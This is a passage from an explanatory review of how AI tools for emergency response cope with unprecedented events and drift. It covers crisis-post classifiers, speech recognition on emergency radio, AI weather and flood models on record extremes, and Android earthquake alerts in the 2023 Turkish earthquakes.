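Seeberger and colleagues split the disasters in each of three collections by date, so that no disaster appeared in both training and testing. From HumAID, one of the collections, they used 12 disasters for training, three for validation and four for testing. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent on the test disasters.

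| Classifier | HumAID | CrisisLex | TREC-IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.6 | 51.8 | 50.4 |
| BERT, with event-specific words masked in training | 69.1 | 54.4 | 52.7 |
| Seeberger and colleagues' own method | 70.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, prompted | 57.8 | 45.3 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 54.2 | 41.7 | 23.5 |

On HumAID, BERT scores only slightly lower than early transformers did on the mixed test set. The comparison is rough because the models differ and Seeberger and colleagues merged two categories, but it shows no sign of the sharp drop seen in damage mapping. For CrisisLex and TREC-IS, they report no matching score on familiar disasters, so the low scores could come from the new events or from harder categories.

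There is better evidence that BERT relies on cues specific to one event. Masking most of the names, hashtags and numbers during training, so that the model has to use the rest of the post, improved the score on all three collections. Seeberger and colleagues also fitted a small classifier to each model's internal representations of the training posts. The classifier fitted to BERT's representations did best on those posts, even though BERT did worse than their own method on new disasters.

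The method has a separate component for each type of event, and users have to specify the type. Every test disaster therefore belonged to a type the method already covered. A type of hazard absent from the training data could be considerably harder to handle.

### Whether larger models have closed the gap

Both LLMs in the table did worse than BERT, even though their prompts included the annotators' guidelines and one example per category. They also took roughly 200 to 400 times as long per post as Seeberger and colleagues' method.

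Part of the difference is probably that a trained classifier learns the annotators' conventions from thousands of examples, such as where they drew the line between asking for donations and collecting them, while a prompted model has only a definition to work from. In Imran and colleagues' test, GPT-4o labelled 24% of urgent requests as rescue, volunteering or donation efforts, often because it treated a general call for help as an effort already under way.

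Imran and colleagues compared six LLMs on HumAID. OpenAI's three models performed best, but they too did worst on floods, where no macro-F1 exceeded 0.70. Their best score on earthquakes was 0.76. Adding up to ten examples per category to the prompt did not consistently improve results.

Newer small models show the same weakness. *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* (Molek, Venable and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that fit on a laptop's graphics card, for use where the internet is down. The best of them, Qwen3 8B, had an F1 of 0.894 on posts about injured or dead people and 0.394 on urgent requests. Another, Gemma 2, found 82% of the urgent requests, but only 9% of the posts it flagged were urgent requests, or about ten false alarms for each real one.

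So general models can now sort some kinds of post well without labelled examples, especially reports of casualties. Urgent requests, which a rescue team presumably most wants to find, remain a problem. The strongest model in these tests is GPT-4o, from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. The tests may also overstate how well LLMs handle new disasters. HumAID has been public since 2021, so an LLM's training data may include its tweets, or news reports about the same disasters, even when BERT's training data does not.

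Even a correct label may be of limited use. Molek and colleagues had GPT-4o count how many of six details each post stated, including the location, what was needed and how many people needed it. Of 1,651 urgent requests, 90% stated two or fewer, and none stated more than four. (GPT-4o's counts appear reliable. They agreed with one researcher's answers on 98.9% of the questions for 60 tweets.)

### Other languages

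Imran and colleagues' six models all did worse on posts about disasters in countries where English is not the native language, even though the posts were in English. Posts in other languages are harder to assess because few labelled collections of them exist.

In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) wrote 100 short emergency scenarios with the help of ChatGPT, machine-translated them into 29 other languages and had Llama 3.2 rate their urgency. The model rated a major gas leak in a residential area as critical in English and Indonesian, high in Spanish, medium in Chinese, low in Marathi and not urgent in Amharic. In 16 of the 30 languages, it failed to give a usable rating for more than a fifth of the scenarios.

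The translations may be partly at fault, since a garbled sentence could deserve a low rating. Ticona and Anastasopoulos report that when native speakers of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi rated the machine translations, their judgements were broadly consistent with those made in English. But only two people rated each language, and none rated Marathi or Amharic, the languages with the worst results for the gas leak. Llama 3.2 also officially supports only eight languages, so a larger model might do much better.

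Translating everything into English first is an obvious remedy. Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested four open models on Covid-19 texts and found that they generally translated into English better than out of it. For Tigrinya, spoken in Ethiopia and Eritrea, the best score was 32.9 into English and 16.8 out of it. The researchers regard any score below 20 as a substantial loss of information. A relief agency might therefore get the gist of a plea for help but be unable to send back reliable instructions. Some of the scores look odd. The translation model NLLB scored 58.1 from English into Western Persian but 3.2 into Dari, a closely related variety, which may reflect a problem in the set-up rather than a real difference in difficulty.

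One result for Bangla is somewhat more encouraging. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) prompted several LLMs to classify the sentiment of comments on Bangladesh's July Uprising, and one reached 76.0% accuracy. But classifying sentiment is a different task from spotting a request for help, and the models often missed sarcasm.

### Speech recognition on radio and emergency calls

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate. If a person speaks N words, and the software replaces S of them with other words, drops D and inserts I that nobody spoke, then

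word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

The rate can exceed 100% if the software inserts enough words. In *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025), OpenAI's speech model Whisper had an error rate of 3.64% on a recording of people reading aloud, though it may have been trained on that recording, which would lower the rate. Emergency audio is much harder to transcribe, and *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (2026) found that the best ready-made model had an error rate of 48.2% on Baltimore police radio.

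Radio messages are short, which leaves a speech model little context. For *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication*, Srivastava, Chou and colleagues (2024) collected about 62,000 police radio transmissions totaling about 46 hours, an average of less than three seconds each. They found that people also had difficulty transcribing them. In *Utilizing Emergency Management Audio Messages for Traffic Incident Management Performance Measures*, Gartner, Vajpayee and colleagues (2026) ran speech models on public safety radio along an Indiana interstate. The average error rate was 33.2% for transmissions of more than 20 words, and the rate was much higher for those of ten words or fewer. Overall, the transcripts fell into two groups, fairly accurate ones and failures, so an average error rate across both describes neither well.

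Watch Duty, a nonprofit wildfire app, depends on such radio traffic. Its reporters, many of them current or former firefighters and dispatchers, listen for news of fires. Watch Duty says a major fire in Los Angeles County can require monitoring more than 20 frequencies at once. Google engineers used over 20,000 hours of past recordings to build the reporters a transcription tool with Gemini, Google's LLM. According to Google's *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (2026), the tool cut the word error rate on degraded radio audio from 38% to 22.34%. These figures are Google's own, and it does not describe the test recordings or the system that scored 38%.

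With a word error rate of 22.34%, a three-word location would come through intact about 47% of the time if errors were independent. Real errors cluster, as they did in Indiana, so this is only a rough guide. In July 2026, the tool flagged the first dispatch to the Railroad Fire in Washington state in under 30 seconds, and Watch Duty's team verified the fire before sending an alert. This success doesn't show how many dispatches the tool misses.

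### Accents, distress and background noise

*TRIDENT* (2025) cites an error rate of 89% for Whisper on Jamaican Patois, which further training on Caribbean speech reduced to 30%. That training used broadcast recordings, and *TRIDENT* argues that emergency callers will be harder to understand because stress pushes them towards a stronger form of the dialect. For software meant to judge distress from the voice, *TRIDENT* cites an accuracy of 63% on laboratory recordings and 45.6% on real emergency calls.

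*Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* also found higher error rates on calls to public services in Scotland than on the read speech, but the calls differed in line quality and style as well as accent. An older study, *AI-based approach for transcribing and classifying unstructured emergency call data*, tested three speech models on real emergency calls in Portuguese and found error rates between 42% and 60%. It used only 100 test calls and had nothing to compare them with, so it also cannot separate the effects of language, distress and the telephone line.

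Moser, Stanic and Sariyar (2025) isolated the effect of noise in *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues*. They generated 99 German emergency dialogues with synthetic voices, added four kinds of background noise at five volumes, and ran six speech-to-text systems on the results. The sound of a crowded public space, such as a railway station, degraded transcription most, and ordinary chatter degraded it very little. Every kind of noise did the most damage at the highest volume, where it was louder than the speech. One system had been further trained on German rescue dialogues, but only about 1.6 hours of them, and it performed poorly on every measure. A commercial system trained on several thousand hours of Swiss and standard German performed best.

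The recordings used synthetic voices, with no panic or shouting over the noise. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of noise but probably understates the difficulty of a real call.

Word error rate also counts every word equally. Moser and colleagues give the example of an instruction to inject adrenaline into a vein, where one wrong word would mean injecting it into a muscle instead, so they also counted errors in medical terms separately. A dispatcher would need a similar count for addresses and words like "not". In police radio, some words were transcribed wrongly more often than others, and *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* found that this bias remained even after further training on police recordings.

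### How an error passes down the chain

Suppose a woman phones to report a fire in her kitchen. The operator asks whether everyone is out of the house, and she answers "uh-uh", meaning no, but the speech recognition system drops the sound. This failure is realistic. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical uses, reports that Google's and Amazon's systems got sounds such as "uh-uh" and "mm-hm" wrong in over 90% of cases.

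The transcript now contains the operator's question followed directly by the woman's description of the smoke. A classifier detects a house fire but no mention of anyone inside, so it labels the call "property damage" instead of "people trapped". The dispatch software then ranks the call below a road accident with injuries, and the nearest crew goes to the accident.

If the woman and the operator spoke 60 words in total, the transcript has a word error rate of 1.7%, far lower than any rate reported above for emergency audio. The classifier's answer was reasonable for the text it received, and its confidence may well be high, because nothing in the text looks wrong. A dispatcher who hears the call has reason to question the category and priority, but one who sees only the classifier's output does not.

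A single mistranscribed word can also make a simple keyword rule fail. Gartner and colleagues' system sends an alert only if the transcript contains words for both a highway and an incident. They give "fire" transcribed as "tire" as an example of a substitution error. That error could suppress the alert if "fire" were the only incident word in the message.

Testing each component separately hides this kind of loss. In Molek and colleagues' second step, which picks out the posts with the most detail, Gemma 3 found 16 of the 18 urgent requests that stated at least four of the six details. But the researchers gave it posts that people had already sorted correctly, so that mistakes in the first step would not affect the second. If Gemma 2 had done the sorting, with its recall of 82%, and the two models' errors were independent, the two steps together would have found only about 73% of the detailed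 requests.

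## Forecasts and warnings for events beyond the record

Forecasts and warnings, unlike calls and posts, have to come before an emergency begins. They matter most when the event is worse than anything in the data behind them. Engineers have no examples of a storm or flood stronger than any on record to train a model on, so the model has to extrapolate from weaker ones.

### How a learned forecast differs from a physical one

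A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves the equations of motion and thermodynamics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between cells. These equations don't include the highest temperature recorded so far, so the model can predict a higher one if today's conditions lead to it. The best-known such model is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

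An AI weather model replaces the equations with a neural network fitted to past weather. FourCastNet, an early example, describes the state x of the atmosphere with 20 variables on a global grid. Its network M predicts the state six hours later,

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ),

where θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. Feeding each output back into the network extends the forecast to 12 hours, 18 hours and so on. Most such models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by running a physics-based model and correcting it with observations. According to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, a trained network runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a leading physics-based model.

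Training reduces the network's average error on past states, but it does not directly constrain M's output for a state unlike any of them. If the network has learned how pressure, wind and heat affect one another, those relationships may still hold in a stronger storm, but if it has only fitted the range of values in its data, its forecasts may drift back towards that range. Standard scores cannot show which of these happens, because the rarest events contribute almost nothing to a global average.

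### Training without the strongest cyclones

Sun and colleagues tested this by removing strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centre, so they deleted every global snapshot from 1979 to 2015 in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones.

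They also made a control set of the same size by randomly deleting snapshots that contained no strong cyclones, and two sets that left out strong cyclones in just one basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of these four reduced sets and five on the full data. The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, so each group of five made 255 forecasts per storm.

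In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all forecasts from networks trained on the full data reached Category 5 pressure, though about a day late. Every forecast from networks trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for the full five days. Forecasters relying on these networks would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, and the output would have contained no sign that the forecast was wrong.

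The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began with a cyclone stronger than any in the training data, the networks predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

The control networks performed about as well as those with the full data, so having less data was not the cause. Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Above the layer of air nearest the surface, the inward pressure force in a cyclone roughly balances the outward forces on the rotating air. The forecasts violated this balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the training data had included strong cyclones. These violations therefore do not explain the difference between the networks, and enforcing the law might not help.

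The networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and such winds are not rare. An agency comparing the networks by the usual scores would have had no reason to reject the ones that badly underestimate the strength of Category 5 storms.

The networks whose training data lacked strong cyclones from only one basin did much better there. They forecast that every test storm would intensify, many to pressures well below 970 hPa. On 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, their forecasts came close to those of the networks trained on the full data. What the networks learned from strong cyclones in one ocean evidently helped them forecast cyclones in another.

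Deep storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way. The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many of these storms, with pressures just as low. But they draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from the heat released when water vapor condenses. A storm is therefore unprecedented for a learned model if its training data contains no storm of the same kind and strength from any region. A storm that is new only to its region may be less of a problem.

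Because the networks differed only in their training data, this experiment is good evidence that missing examples caused the failure. It is weaker evidence of how well a model would forecast the next record storm. The deletion left a gap between Category 2 and Category 5, and a real record would usually exceed the previous one by much less. Sun and colleagues tested one fairly old model on one kind of event. They expect the result to hold for other AI models that learn in a similar way, but they call this speculation.

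### Local records in ordinary years

Retraining a large model many times takes a lot of computation. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) instead tested existing models on records that occurred after the training period. They counted a heat or wind record when the value at a grid cell was above every ERA5 value for that cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, and a cold record when the temperature was below every such value. In 2020, land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

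Even the heat records make up less than 0.1% of that year's readings, which came twice a day from 244,450 cells. These records also represent far fewer separate events, because a single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

Three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) were compared with HRES, a single high-resolution run of ECMWF's physics-based model. Over all of 2020, the AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking events, HRES did better at almost every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes), and its advantage was greatest at short lead times. The results for 2018 were similar.

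The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The models forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm, as if each place had a soft limit near its most extreme training value. Any imperfect forecast would show some of this growth, because the largest records include many cases in which the forecast fell short. But HRES underestimated heat and wind records far less, and its error on cold records stayed nearly constant.

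Selecting cases by their outcome can also favor models that exaggerate. A model that forecast extreme heat every day would score well on days that turned out extremely hot. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES again had smaller errors. HRES also performed better when they evaluated it and the AI models against the same reference data.

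A local record, though, is a weaker test of extrapolation than the missing cyclones. A temperature that breaks the May record in one place may be ordinary there in July, so a model may have learned from many days just as hot. The AI models' errors may therefore have causes other than a failure to extrapolate. The study also left out rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable, so it doesn't show how well the models forecast flooding rain.

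### An average compared with a single run

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, objected that the comparison with HRES was unfair. GraphCast and similar models learn by minimising squared error. For an uncertain temperature Y and a forecast c, the expected squared error is

E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)²,

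which is smallest when c = E[Y]. The best output for such a model is therefore the average of the possible outcomes, known as the conditional mean because it depends on the current weather. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, which may include an extreme.

Suppose the record is 38°C, and conditions like today's lead to 40°C on 30% of days and 34°C on the rest. The forecast that minimizes squared error is the average, 35.8°C, on every such day, so it never predicts a record. A physics-based run with the right odds would predict 40°C on 30% of those days. Averaging could therefore explain why the AI models forecast too few records.

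Averaging is a weaker explanation for their larger errors. On days that reach 40°C, the averaged forecast is 4.2 degrees too low. Without further information about which days will reach 40°C, the physics-based run forecasts 40°C on 30% of them and 34°C on the rest. Its forecasts are also 4.2 degrees too low on average, and its root-mean-square error is higher, at 5.0 degrees. A single run therefore has no advantage on record days unless it uses better information or tends to forecast temperatures that are too high.

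HRES may well have had such an advantage. Wessel and colleagues found that its forecasts of heat records were above the average of ECMWF's other runs in more than 80% of cases, compared with about half for an ordinary run. Its finer grid may be part of the reason. But HRES outperformed the AI models most at short lead times, when there is the least uncertainty to average over, so this advantage probably explains only some of the gap that Zhang and colleagues measured.

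### Ensembles on record heat

Forecasting centres usually run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same moment whose spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. Comparing one ensemble with another avoids judging an average against a single forecast. Wessel and colleagues tested ECMWF's 50-member ensemble and two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, GenCast and FGN (Google calls the versions in daily use WeatherNext Gen and WeatherNext 2), on heat over land in 2022. They also tested a version of the ECMWF ensemble whose average and spread were corrected using its errors in 2018 and 2019.

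| Heat records in 2022 | ECMWF ensemble | ECMWF, corrected | GenCast | FGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records observed for each one forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

The ranges in the first row cover lead times from half a day to five days. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the record occurred and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and the second row shows how much lower each score was than the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble's.

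The ECMWF ensemble's misses include London's temperature on 19 July 2022. Thirty-six hours ahead, every member forecast a lower temperature than the one that occurred, while both AI ensembles still gave that temperature a substantial probability.

The simple correction removed most of ECMWF's disadvantage in the first row. Much of that disadvantage therefore came from ensemble members that were too similar and often too cool, which does not prove that a physics-based model struggles to produce record heat. But the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, and its Brier score remained worse than those of the AI ensembles.

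The results also depend on which dataset is used to check the forecasts. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022, and ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which it starts its forecasts, contains 795,818. Only 317,268 appear in both. The table uses the operational analysis, on which Google had fine-tuned both AI models. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, the AI ensembles lost most of their lead, and ECMWF did better on some measures.

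The AI ensembles also did better when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. Between 50% and 52% of the record temperatures at stations were hotter than every member of an AI ensemble, compared with 62% to 63% for the ECMWF ensemble. Part of the shortfall arises because each forecast covers a cell more than 20 km across, which smooths out local hot spots. Even so, a town relying on one of the AI ensembles would have received only forecasts that were too low in about half of the record cases.

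This is better evidence for a heat-warning service than the comparison with HRES, because it tests the kind of forecast that such services use. But it covers only one year and one variable, and it uses the ECMWF ensemble from before an upgrade to a finer grid. Wessel and colleagues also acknowledge that it does not show that AI models can extrapolate. The cyclone experiment suggests one way to reconcile the results. A model may be able to forecast a local heat record if its training data include similar heat elsewhere, but the data would include no similar example for the strongest cyclone anywhere.

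### Better tracks, weaker winds

Cyclone forecasts have to get both the place and the strength right. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, GenCast and the ECMWF ensemble on the 2025 cyclones that reached hurricane strength. To score the tracks, they converted the positions in each ensemble into a probability map and measured the probability at the storm's actual location. FGN did better than the ECMWF ensemble on about 90% of the storms, and GenCast did better than the ECMWF ensemble on 78%.

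These percentages cover 41 of the 53 storms. The other 12 were excluded because too few members contained a storm that the tracking software could match to the real one. The score also excludes members without a matching storm. Excluding those members probably did not favour the AI models, since the software matched 79% of FGN's members and 78% of GenCast's, compared with 66% of ECMWF's.

Both AI models underestimated the strongest winds at short and intermediate lead times. The winds in ECMWF's forecasts stayed within 10% of the reference, which was again ECMWF's own operational analysis. Intensities in the AI forecasts were closer to those in ERA5, where cyclone winds are even weaker. Training on ERA5 before fine-tuning could explain this, though Chalumeau and colleagues caution that the resemblance does not prove it.

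In the forecast storms, as in real cyclones, stronger winds still went with lower central pressure. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the reference data. FGN reproduced this relationship even though its training scored each variable and location separately.

The accurate track forecasts and underestimated winds are similar to what Sun and colleagues found, but these models had strong cyclones in their training data. Having too few examples of strong cyclones could still contribute to the underestimated winds, as could other limits of the training data. The benchmark was not designed to separate these causes. It pools all hurricane-strength storms and does not single out any stronger than those in the training data.

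It also includes only storms known to have formed, so it leaves out false alarms. In TCBench, an earlier benchmark that Chalumeau and colleagues cite, a US physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the AI ensembles tested. For now, an emergency manager has good reason to use FGN to forecast where a storm will go, but should be wary of using its wind forecasts to decide whether a shelter will withstand the storm.

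### A ceiling on predicted floods

River forecasters often use long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM processes weather data day by day and carries a memory from each day to the next. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained five LSTMs on 196 Swiss river catchments and found that the networks' structure caps the flow they can predict.

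Each network has 64 memory cells. The value c in a cell passes through a tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. An output gate o, between 0 and 1, then scales the result:

h = o · tanh(c).

The predicted flow is a weighted sum of these outputs plus a constant,

flow = b + w₁h₁ + … + w₆₄h₆₄.

Each h stays between −1 and 1, so the predicted flow can never exceed b + |w₁| + … + |w₆₄|, however much rain falls. This ceiling averaged 73 mm a day across the five networks, with flow expressed as a depth of water spread over the catchment. That is far below the largest flood in the training data, which reached 183 mm a day.

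To see how close the networks came to their limit, Baste and colleagues took 201 dates of heavy rain in 25 catchments and replaced the recorded rainfall with the amount expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The highest flow the networks predicted was 60 mm, after 304 mm of rain in one day. They predicted no higher flow when given an impossible 1,000 mm a day for several days.

For comparison, they built a hybrid model in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional water-balance model. In this model, rain that enters the catchment must flow out, evaporate or remain in storage. In the three catchments with the strongest response, the 300-year rainfall was 39% greater than the 50-year rainfall. The hybrid predicted 51% more flow for the larger rainfall, while the LSTMs predicted only 6% more. The hybrid's prediction is more plausible because a larger share of additional rain runs off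 when the ground is already soaked.

The tanh function is only part of the reason. In the one-day tests, many memory cells were well short of their limits, but the gates that control what enters the memory kept out much of the signal from the extra rain. Larger networks and more varied data raised the ceiling on predictions but did not solve the problem.

| Flow in mm a day | Ceiling | Highest reached | Largest flow in training |
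|---|---|---|---|
| 64 cells, Swiss data | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 cells, Swiss data | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 cells, Swiss and US data | 194 | 110 | 299 |

Training could have produced larger weights and a higher ceiling. But flows above 73 mm made up only about 0.01% of the training data, so fitting them would have reduced the average error very little and might have made predictions of ordinary flows less accurate. Baste and colleagues could not tell how much this scarcity, the squared-error loss and noisy measurements each contributed to the ceiling. Making floods count more in training improves predictions of the peaks but lowers overall performance, and other remedies, such as adding simulated extremes to the training data, also have drawbacks.

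These experiments show that the ceiling exists, but not how large the error would be in a real flood. No measured flow corresponds to the invented rainfall, and changing the rain alone may create combinations of weather that would not occur. The hybrid was also less accurate than the LSTMs on the same 201 dates with their real rainfall, with a typical error of 1.22 mm a day against 1.08 mm.

In an earlier test cited by Baste and colleagues, an LSTM trained without the largest US floods forecast the most extreme events better than one conventional model and only slightly worse than another. The case for a hybrid or physics-based check is strongest for small, steep catchments such as these Swiss ones, where real floods can exceed the highest flow the LSTM can predict. A forecaster can calculate that limit from the trained weights before any flood and compare it with the river's history.

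### Android alerts in the Turkish earthquakes of 2023

Earthquake warnings leave much less time than weather forecasts. In Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system, when a stationary phone's motion sensors detect a sudden change in acceleration, the phone sends its data and approximate location to a server. The server combines reports from many phones to confirm an earthquake and estimate its position and magnitude. The system then warns people in the affected area, ideally before the slower and more damaging waves arrive.

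*Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) describes two kinds of warning. "Be Aware" is an ordinary notification for light shaking. "Take Action", for stronger shaking, fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm. The estimated magnitude determines how far each warning is sent, so an underestimate leaves people in danger without a "Take Action" warning.

Android's earthquake warning system is not a learned model in the same sense as FourCastNet. Google has tuned its magnitude estimate using past earthquakes, and *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* reports adjustments for local rock and buildings. Google sets the size of the warning area using relations between magnitude and shaking from ShakeAlert, the US warning system. Stogaitis does not say whether any step uses a neural network. But any system that engineers tune on past events, by machine learning or by hand, can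 fail on a larger event.

On 6 February 2023, an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 struck southern Turkey, the largest that Google's Android earthquake alert system had detected. The system estimated the magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9, according to Particle.news' *Google Acknowledges Android Alert Failure in Turkey Quake and Unveils Algorithm Overhaul*. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so an earthquake of 4.9 releases about 20,000 times less energy than one of 7.8. The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* reports that the system sent "Take Action" alerts to 469 phones. About half a million phones got "Be Aware" alerts, some of them after the shaking had started.

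A second earthquake, of magnitude 7.5, followed the same day. Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* reports that the system first estimated its magnitude at 6.1, then raised the estimate to 6.3. This time 8,158 phones received "Take Action" alerts and nearly four million received "Be Aware" alerts.

One likely cause was that the algorithm monitored an earthquake for at most 10 seconds. In a very large earthquake, the fault can keep breaking for much longer, so the first seconds may not reveal the earthquake's final size. Google's engineers lengthened the initial assessment and excluded phones with too much background shaking. They also stopped alerts from making phones vibrate, because the vibration interfered with detecting aftershocks.

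They then ran the new algorithm on the data from the magnitude 7.8 earthquake. It would have sent "Take Action" to about 10 million phones, with up to 35 seconds' warning, and "Be Aware" to 67 million, according to *Las alertas de Google ofrecen advertencias de terremotos rápidas y baratas*. The rerun shows that the phones had recorded enough data for a far better warning. But it is weak evidence of how the new algorithm would perform in the next great earthquake, because the engineers already knew how the old algorithm had failed in this one.

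Google also reports that the median error of its first magnitude estimates fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. Like the global scores of weather models, this figure mostly reflects ordinary events. The system had detected more than 18,000 earthquakes by July 2025, and very few of them can have been as large as those in Turkey.

A magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025 was a new but much easier test of the updated algorithm. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), most of them Google staff, found in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* that the system detected the earthquake in 5.3 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. Of the people in the area where shaking could be felt, 90% lived where a timely alert was available, typically almost a minute before the shaking.

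That 90% is for "Be Aware" alerts and includes even weak shaking. The magnitude estimate started at 4.8 and rose no higher than about 6.0, so the area for the louder "Take Action" alert stayed mostly offshore. About 8 million people experienced moderate or stronger shaking, but only about 117,000 of them were in that area, and the alert would have reached them 7 to 18 seconds after that shaking began.

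## Gradual change in climate, sensors, hospitals and behaviour

A record-breaking storm or earthquake can expose a model's weakness in a day, but drift takes longer and may cause no sudden failure. The software works as it did at launch, and its sensors and databases may all work as designed. Meanwhile, fires grow larger, an agency buys new cameras, a hospital changes when it orders tests, and people begin to act on the system's warnings. The people who make such changes often have no reason to know that a model depends on what they are changing.

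### Fires and floods in a changing climate

The area of western US forest that burns each year grew about tenfold between 1985 and 2024, as Williams, Hansen and colleagues (2025) report in *The Western United States Large Forest-Fire Stochastic Simulator (WULFFSS) 1.0*. Warming and drying were the main causes, but a century of putting fires out also left many dry forests with more fuel, so an equally hot summer can now burn more forest. This is concept shift for a model that receives data on weather but not fuel. The same weather can also burn less forest than before, because burnt land tends to limit new fires for 5 to 20 years.

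Williams, Hansen and colleagues built a statistical model of these fires that does include fuel. Its simulated number of fires per year had a correlation of 0.85 with the real number, and 0.82 for years left out of training. This test doesn't show that the model can withstand drift, because the researchers left out blocks of three or four years and trained on the years both before and after. A model tested on the 1990s had already learned from the 2010s, whereas an agency forecasting next year's fires has no later data to train on. In California and Nevada, the model explained only 17–18% of the variation between years, and it predicted too many fires in 2020–2022 and 2024. The researchers suggest, among other reasons, that the region had put more resources into detecting and suppressing fires, and that drought and beetles had thinned out the fuel.

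Training on earlier years and testing on later ones is a fairer test of drift. *Trustworthy Data-Driven Wildfire Risk Prediction and Understanding in Western Canada* (2026) trains on 2000–2020 and tests on 2023–2024, and accepts the resulting label shift as realistic. Even this kind of test can hide a decline in the model's performance, because more alarms turn out to be right when there are more fires. *CanadaFireSat* (2025) warns that extreme fires in its test year may have made its model look better than it was.

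For floods, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBench*, trained eight learned models on US rivers from 1986 to 2010 and tested them on 2011 to 2022. They measured overall accuracy by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the river's average flow. The best model, an LSTM, scored 0.674 across 162 river basins, against 0.644 for the National Water Model, the physics-based model in operational use in the US. On days of peak flow, however, the learned models predicted 27–44% too little water and the National Water Model 13% too little. (The National Water Model's developers may have calibrated it on some of the test years, which would favour it.)

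Most of that shortfall is probably not due to drift, because the LSTMs in the Swiss experiments also underestimated large floods for reasons present from the first day of use. In a more informative test of change over time, Sun, Zhang and colleagues retrained the models each year for five years and tested each version on the following five years. The LSTM's score varied by less than 0.02 and averaged 0.679. The LSTM trained only on data up to 2010 did almost as well on its own test period, so the lack of recent data seems to have made little difference. This is a rough comparison because the test years differ, and the overall score is a poor measure of how well the models predict floods.

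River models can also become less accurate over time because they rely on a fixed description of each basin, including its average rainfall and the share that falls as snow. *HydroTuring* (2026) ran a released LSTM flood model on an artificially warmed climate and found that it responded more strongly when the description changed along with the weather. An operator who updates only the weather would therefore see a weaker response to warming. The experiment used an average basin and invented weather, so it doesn't show how large the error would be on a real river. A fixed description also leaves out dams and suburbs built later.

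### New cameras and other instruments

After a US disaster, Civil Air Patrol volunteers photograph the area from small aircraft, and emergency managers have to find the useful pictures among tens of thousands. For *LADI v2*, Scheele, Picchione and Liu (2024) collected 9,963 of these photographs to train and test classifiers that label what each one shows. The 8,030 training and 892 validation images come from disasters in 2015–2022, and the 1,041 test images come from 2023.

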